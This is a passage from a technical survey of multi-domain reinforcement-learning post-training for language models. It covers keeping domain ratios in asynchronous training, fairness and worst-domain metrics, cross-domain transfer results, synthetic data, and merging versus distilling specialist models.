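### Keeping the chosen ratios when domains run at different speeds

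Many large training systems are asynchronous, meaning they generate rollouts and update the model at the same time. Rollouts from fast domains then reach the trainer sooner. Short function calls may take seconds, while a program has to be written and then tested. Choosing the next domain therefore does not fully determine what the model trains on.

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, correct for this by changing how often they start prompts from each domain. If w_d is the target share of domain d and a_d its actual share of completed rollouts so far, the probability of drawing the domain next is proportional to

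w_d × (w_d / a_d)

with the ratio in brackets limited to between 0.1 and 10. The correction begins after 50 completed rollouts.

A 15-billion-parameter model was trained on five domains with verifiable rewards. Function calling supplied 20.5% of the first 2,928 rollouts, against a target of 10%, and logic puzzles supplied 5.7%, against a target of 15%. If the other domains were near their targets, the sampling formula would then draw about 4% of new prompts from function calling and 33% from logic. After 683,000 rollouts, the actual and target shares differed by an average of 0.027 percentage points. These shares cover the whole run, so individual batches could have deviated more.

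The system applies the correction before removing zero-gradient prompts, so unlike the ratio-preserving sampler in Multi-Task GRPO, the correction does not control each domain's share of the remaining prompts. Pardinas and colleagues did not train a model without the correction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

*MintAct* (2026) controls the domain ratios when the trainer takes rollouts from the queue. It pauses rollout generation for a fast domain once that domain is a full batch ahead of the slowest one, relative to their quotas. To keep the trainer from sitting idle, the system waits only up to a time limit, then fills the batch from whichever domains have rollouts ready. A domain that is slow because its tasks are long can therefore still fall below its quota.

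## What fairness and generalisation mean here, and what they cost

A trainer can hold the domains to almost any ratio, but the right ratio depends on what counts as a good result. The experiments described so far used several measures, and the choice of measure can change which of two models looks better.

### Five measures, two models

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 80% in code, 50% in law and 10% in chemistry. Code supplies 80% of the training prompts, and law and chemistry 10% each. Two different training runs turn it into model A and model B:

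| | Model A | Model B | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 88% | 80% | A |
| Law | 50% | 75% | B |
| Chemistry | 30% | 25% | A |
| Plain average over domains | 56% | 60% | B |
| Share-weighted average | 78.4% | 74.0% | A |
| Worst-domain accuracy | 30% | 25% | A |
| Gap between best and worst | 58 points | 55 points | B |
| Mean relative change | +70% | +67% | A |

The plain average is the chance of a correct answer if we pick a domain at random and then a prompt from it. It depends on how developers define the domains. If they split code into three programming languages, and each model is equally accurate on all three, code makes up three of the five domains and A moves ahead with 68.8% against 68.0%.

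The share-weighted average is the accuracy on prompts drawn from the domains in the same proportions as the training data, so splitting a domain doesn't change it. It predicts the accuracy users will see only if their prompts follow those proportions too.

Worst-domain accuracy is the accuracy a user gets when asking only about the model's weakest domain. The gap between the best and worst domain scores measures only inequality, and B does better on it here even though its best and worst scores are both lower than A's.

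Mean relative change is the average percentage by which training raised each domain's score. It gives heavy weight to domains that started low. A's chemistry score rose from 10% to 30%, which counts as +200%, while the rise in code from 80% to 88% counts as +10%. Counting errors instead of correct answers reverses the ranking, because A removes an average of 21% of the errors in each domain and B removes 22%.

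Noise distorts the minimum and the gap more than it distorts the averages. If a model has a true accuracy of 60% in each of ten domains, and each domain's test has 200 questions, the lowest measured score will be about 55% on average. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 11 points, even though the true gap is zero.

### Subjects and people

When a model answers chemistry questions badly, this may be unfair to the people who ask them, but not to chemistry itself. How much a low score in a rare subject matters therefore depends on how many people need the subject and how much a wrong answer harms them. Questions about drug interactions may be rare but dangerous to get wrong, and no measure in the table accounts for this.

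Measuring by subject can also completely hide unfairness between groups of people. Suppose 95% of users write in standard English and get correct answers 80% of the time in every subject, while the other 5% write in a dialect and get correct answers 40% of the time in every subject. Accuracy is then 78% in every subject, including the worst, and the gap between subjects is zero. Reweighting the subjects would do nothing to close the gap between the two groups of users. Developers need labels for the populations themselves, such as the patients' age and sex in EQPO.

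Preference data add a further difficulty because populations may disagree about which answer is correct. Accuracy for a population then has to mean agreement with its own judgements, since better performance by the majority's standards would not help it.

### The worst-off or the average

Aiming for the highest average accuracy can justify serious harm to a few users. If 99 users each gain one percentage point and one user loses 90, the average still rises. This is most troubling when the domains are populations, because the same person bears the loss on every request. When the domains are subjects, a user who asks mainly about code and sometimes about chemistry can have losses in one offset by gains in the other. The case for putting the worst-off first is therefore stronger for populations than for subjects, although uncertainty about future use is a separate reason to protect weak subjects.

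The argument for using the average is that it counts every user. If users ask in the same proportions as the training data, A gives 44 more correct answers than B per 1,000 prompts. A strict worst-domain rule would accept a fall in A's code score from 88% to 35% in return for a rise in chemistry from 30% to 31%. The rule also does not depend on how many users the worst domain has, or on whether its score is low only because the labels are noisy. Trade-offs in practice have usually been milder. DISCO mostly lowered scores in the common domains by less than two points, and Multi-Task GRPO lets developers limit the loss through λ.

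One objection applies specifically to the gap, which can shrink without making anyone better off. If A's code score fell to 50%, for example, the gap would shrink from 58 points to 20. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down in classifiers to measuring fairness only by the disparity between groups while ignoring welfare and priority for the worse off. It calls for levelling up instead, but accepts that real improvement can be slow, may require new data and is not always possible.

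Levelling down doesn't change worst-domain accuracy. A's minimum is 30% whether its code score is 88% or 50%. Developers could break such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores and, if those are also equal, the third-lowest. A's second-lowest score is 50% either way, so the third-lowest (88% or 50%) would break the tie. Developers could also use the geometric mean, which falls whenever any score falls and gives extra weight to low ones. It is 50.9% for A and 53.1% for B, and A's would drop to 42.2% if its code score fell to 50%.

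### What a worst-case guarantee covers

A model may face new prompts from a rare domain, a different mixture of the domains it knows, or a domain absent from training. Worst-domain training gives a guarantee only for a different mixture, because no mixture can have a higher loss than the worst domain. A's accuracy is at least 30% on any mixture, and B's is at least 25%. Despite its lower minimum, B does better on some mixtures. If 60% of the prompts are about law and 40% about chemistry, A scores 42% and B 55%.

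The guarantee assumes the mix of prompts within each domain stays the same. If chemists start asking harder questions, accuracy may fall below the floor. It also assumes developers know the true losses, whereas training minimises those on the training examples. The two can differ greatly for a rare domain, as Sagawa and colleagues found with their bird photographs.

The objective takes the maximum loss over the training domains only, so it places no limit on the loss for a domain absent from training. Any benefit to that domain has to come from transfer, meaning that training on one domain improves another. *REASONING GYM* (2025) tests this by training on one category of generated problems and evaluating on others. It reports gains of 21.8% in algebra after training on games and 13.3% in cognition tasks after training on logic. The reward includes a small bonus for the right format, which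 models learned early, so better formatting may explain part of these gains.

### How much one domain gains from another

Most studies of transfer use verifiable rewards. In *When Domains Interact*, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 prompts from a single domain and tested it on all four. Accuracy changed by these numbers of points:

| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
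| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on other domains gave the model 71% to 94% of the gain in mathematics that training on mathematics gave, compared with 5% to 17% for logic. A small share of the training data would therefore reduce the gain slightly in mathematics and a great deal in logic. Weighting domains by rarity would not account for this difference.

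Some of this transfer is probably the model learning how to present an answer. The model started at around 10% on GPQA, the science test, and reached 19.6% after training on mathematics, still below the 25% or so expected from guessing among the four options. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the starting model had already had supervised training and scored 42.7% on GPQA. Mathematics training raised that score to 58.5%, compared with only 53.8% for science training.

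Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar division with larger models. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable examples, and drew 3,000 prompts from each of its six domains. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and 32B on each domain separately and on all 18,000 prompts together. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, while performance on logic, predicting what programs do, and answering questions about tables improved mainly with training on their own data. Training on the mixture matched or beat single-domain training. But the mixture contained all 3,000 prompts from each domain, so the comparison shows that adding other domains did little harm but doesn't test whether fewer prompts per domain would be enough.

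Cheng and colleagues suggest that transfer works where the model saw plenty of similar material in pretraining, and *When Domains Interact* offers the same explanation. If they are right, rare domains will often gain less from transfer, because a domain that is rare in post-training will often have been rare in pretraining too. Training on other domains also helped much more on easy mathematics and code tests than on hard ones. On Zebra puzzles, three 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored at most 1%, while a model of the same size trained on all of Guru scored 39.4%.

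Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, varied the shares of mathematics and general questions while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Averaging their scores over the five general tests and the two mathematical ones gives:

| Training data | General tests | Mathematics tests | All seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| General questions only | 49.2 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
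| Mathematics only | 51.2 | 74.3 | 57.8 |
| Datasets in natural proportions | 50.5 | 68.5 | 55.7 |
| Two general questions per mathematical one | 52.8 | 71.3 | 58.1 |

Training on mathematics alone gave better results on general questions than training on general questions alone. Akter and colleagues report that their best mixture beats mathematics-only training by 1.61 points on the general tests, but by only 0.30 over all seven tests, because the mixture scores 3 points lower in mathematics.

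Based on the dataset sizes in the paper, the natural mixture should also contain about two general questions for every mathematical one, yet it scores 2.5 points lower. If the sampling followed those sizes, the domain shares were practically the same, so the difference must come from which datasets supplied the prompts within each domain, or from chance. Choosing good data within a domain may then matter more than the domain's share.

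Transfer can also be harmful. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. There is less evidence on learned rewards. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and chat. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with checked answers did. Training with a verifier soon stopped improving open-ended answers, whatever the prompts. Preference data may therefore be useful well beyond the domains they come from.

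### Collecting or generating more data

Repeating or upweighting 100 chemistry pairs leaves only 100 different pairs to learn from. Collecting 800 more would give the domain the same ninefold influence and far more variety. Of these remedies, only collecting more pairs directly addresses poor performance on new prompts.

The amount of raw data in a domain is a poor guide to how much will remain after filtering. Cheng and colleagues started with 232,000 science questions and kept 3,600 after removing duplicates and questions that were unsuitable or too easy or that seemed to have wrong answers. They kept 54,400 mathematics questions, so mathematics makes up about 59% of the finished collection and science about 4%.

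Language models can write the missing examples. Akter and colleagues generated about 193,000 multiple-choice questions and 100,000 mathematics problems. The multiple-choice questions written from scratch had no known answers, so the researchers used the answer that another model, DeepSeek-R1, gave most often across several attempts. These answers are least reliable where DeepSeek-R1 is weak, which may also be where developers lack data. Training only on the generated multiple-choice questions raised the average score across all tests from 44.8 to 45.7. Training only on the generated mathematics problems lowered it to 41.5, despite a large gain in mathematics.

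Developers can cover more languages by translating data they already have. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes translating English examples of mathematics, code and science into Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese for supervised training. Translation helps the model work in those languages, but it can't supply the preferences of the people who speak them, which developers have to collect by asking.

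### Training specialists and combining them

Another option is to train a separate model on each domain, so that a rare domain no longer competes with common ones for space in the batch. Most developers want to end up with a single model, and there are two main ways to get there. If θ₀ is the starting model and θ_d the specialist for domain d, merging adds up the changes that each specialist learned:

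merged model = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + (θ_K − θ₀)]

where λ scales the sum and is unrelated to the λ in Multi-Task GRPO. Distillation instead trains a single student on its own answers, with the specialist for each domain as the teacher, as in RM-OPD.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, compared both with ordinary joint training on mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use. All rewards were verifiable. The largest shortfall in this table is the most by which the single model trails the relevant specialist on any of eight benchmarks, and the cost includes training the specialists:

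| Qwen3 model and measure | Merging | Joint training | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, average score | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| 4B, largest shortfall | 8.0 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| 4B, GPU-hours | 5,220 | 3,042 | 5,960 |
| 8B, average score | 53.7 | 54.6 | 53.2 |
| 8B, largest shortfall | 5.8 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 8B, GPU-hours | 4,670 | 3,138 | 5,569 |

The averages differ by at most 1.4 points, so anyone looking only at them would choose joint training because it takes less compute. *To Mix or To Merge* likewise found that joint training matched separate training with distillation using 58.3% of the GPU-hours. But the largest shortfalls are clearly smaller with distillation. Merging and joint training lose most on instruction following, which gained little from the other domains. Instruction following had 19% of the prompts in joint training, nearly as many as mathematics, which had 25%.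 On mathematics, the jointly trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the specialist by about 7 points with only two thirds as many mathematical prompts.

Distillation has its own imbalance. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) distilled specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following into a model with 3 billion parameters. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the gradient, because its answers are short. The student recovered 35.6% of the specialists' improvement over their common starting point, while simple merging recovered 71.7%.

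Gao and colleagues then balanced the tokens, gave more weight to the domains in which the student was furthest from its teacher, and recalculated the student's probabilities before every update. Recovery rose to 83.4%. The second change is a form of worst-domain weighting, with the specialist as the benchmark for what is achievable. These figures come from one student, so the 0.8-point lead over merging on the average score is uncertain.

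NVIDIA's reports show that it moved towards specialists as the number of domains grew. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training on all tasks at once, where earlier models had separate stages, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) keeps the ratio of domains fixed in every batch. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that joint training helps prevent the model from getting worse at individual tasks. The Super model still trains on software engineering separately, because those rollouts are slow, and on human preferences last.

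By the time of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, each domain supplied so few samples per batch that NVIDIA considered its learning signal diluted, so the company trained more than ten specialists after the joint stage and distilled them into one model. A larger batch would have made each domain's gradient less noisy without changing the effective shares. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) keeps joint training as the basis for specialists, but now combines verifiable and preference rewards in that stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a specialist for each domain from the start, first on supervised examples and then with GRPO, before distilling them. These reports explain what the companies chose, but they are not controlled comparisons.

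A student model that matches its specialist teacher on familiar tests may not do well on others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B and distilled each into a fresh copy of that model. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests. On harder competition problems, the original model averaged about 79%, while the specialists scored 11.4 points lower and the students 8.6 points lower.

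The researchers' method of sorting the tests exaggerates the specialists' losses. A test counted as familiar only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original model's score, so at least one specialist lost 3% or more on every remaining test. The students also lost 3.0 points on the same hard tests when the teacher was a larger general model, so their losses did not come only from the specialists. Combining a stronger teacher with broader training data removed the loss. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained on five domains and found no decline in factual recall or in reasoning over long documents, neither of which was in their training data.

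Skills were harder to transfer in combination than separately. Wang, Zhou and colleagues distilled two teachers, one for code and one for long documents, into a single student. The student improved on separate tests of each skill, but on coding tasks that involved long documents, it did about as well as before training and worse than either teacher.
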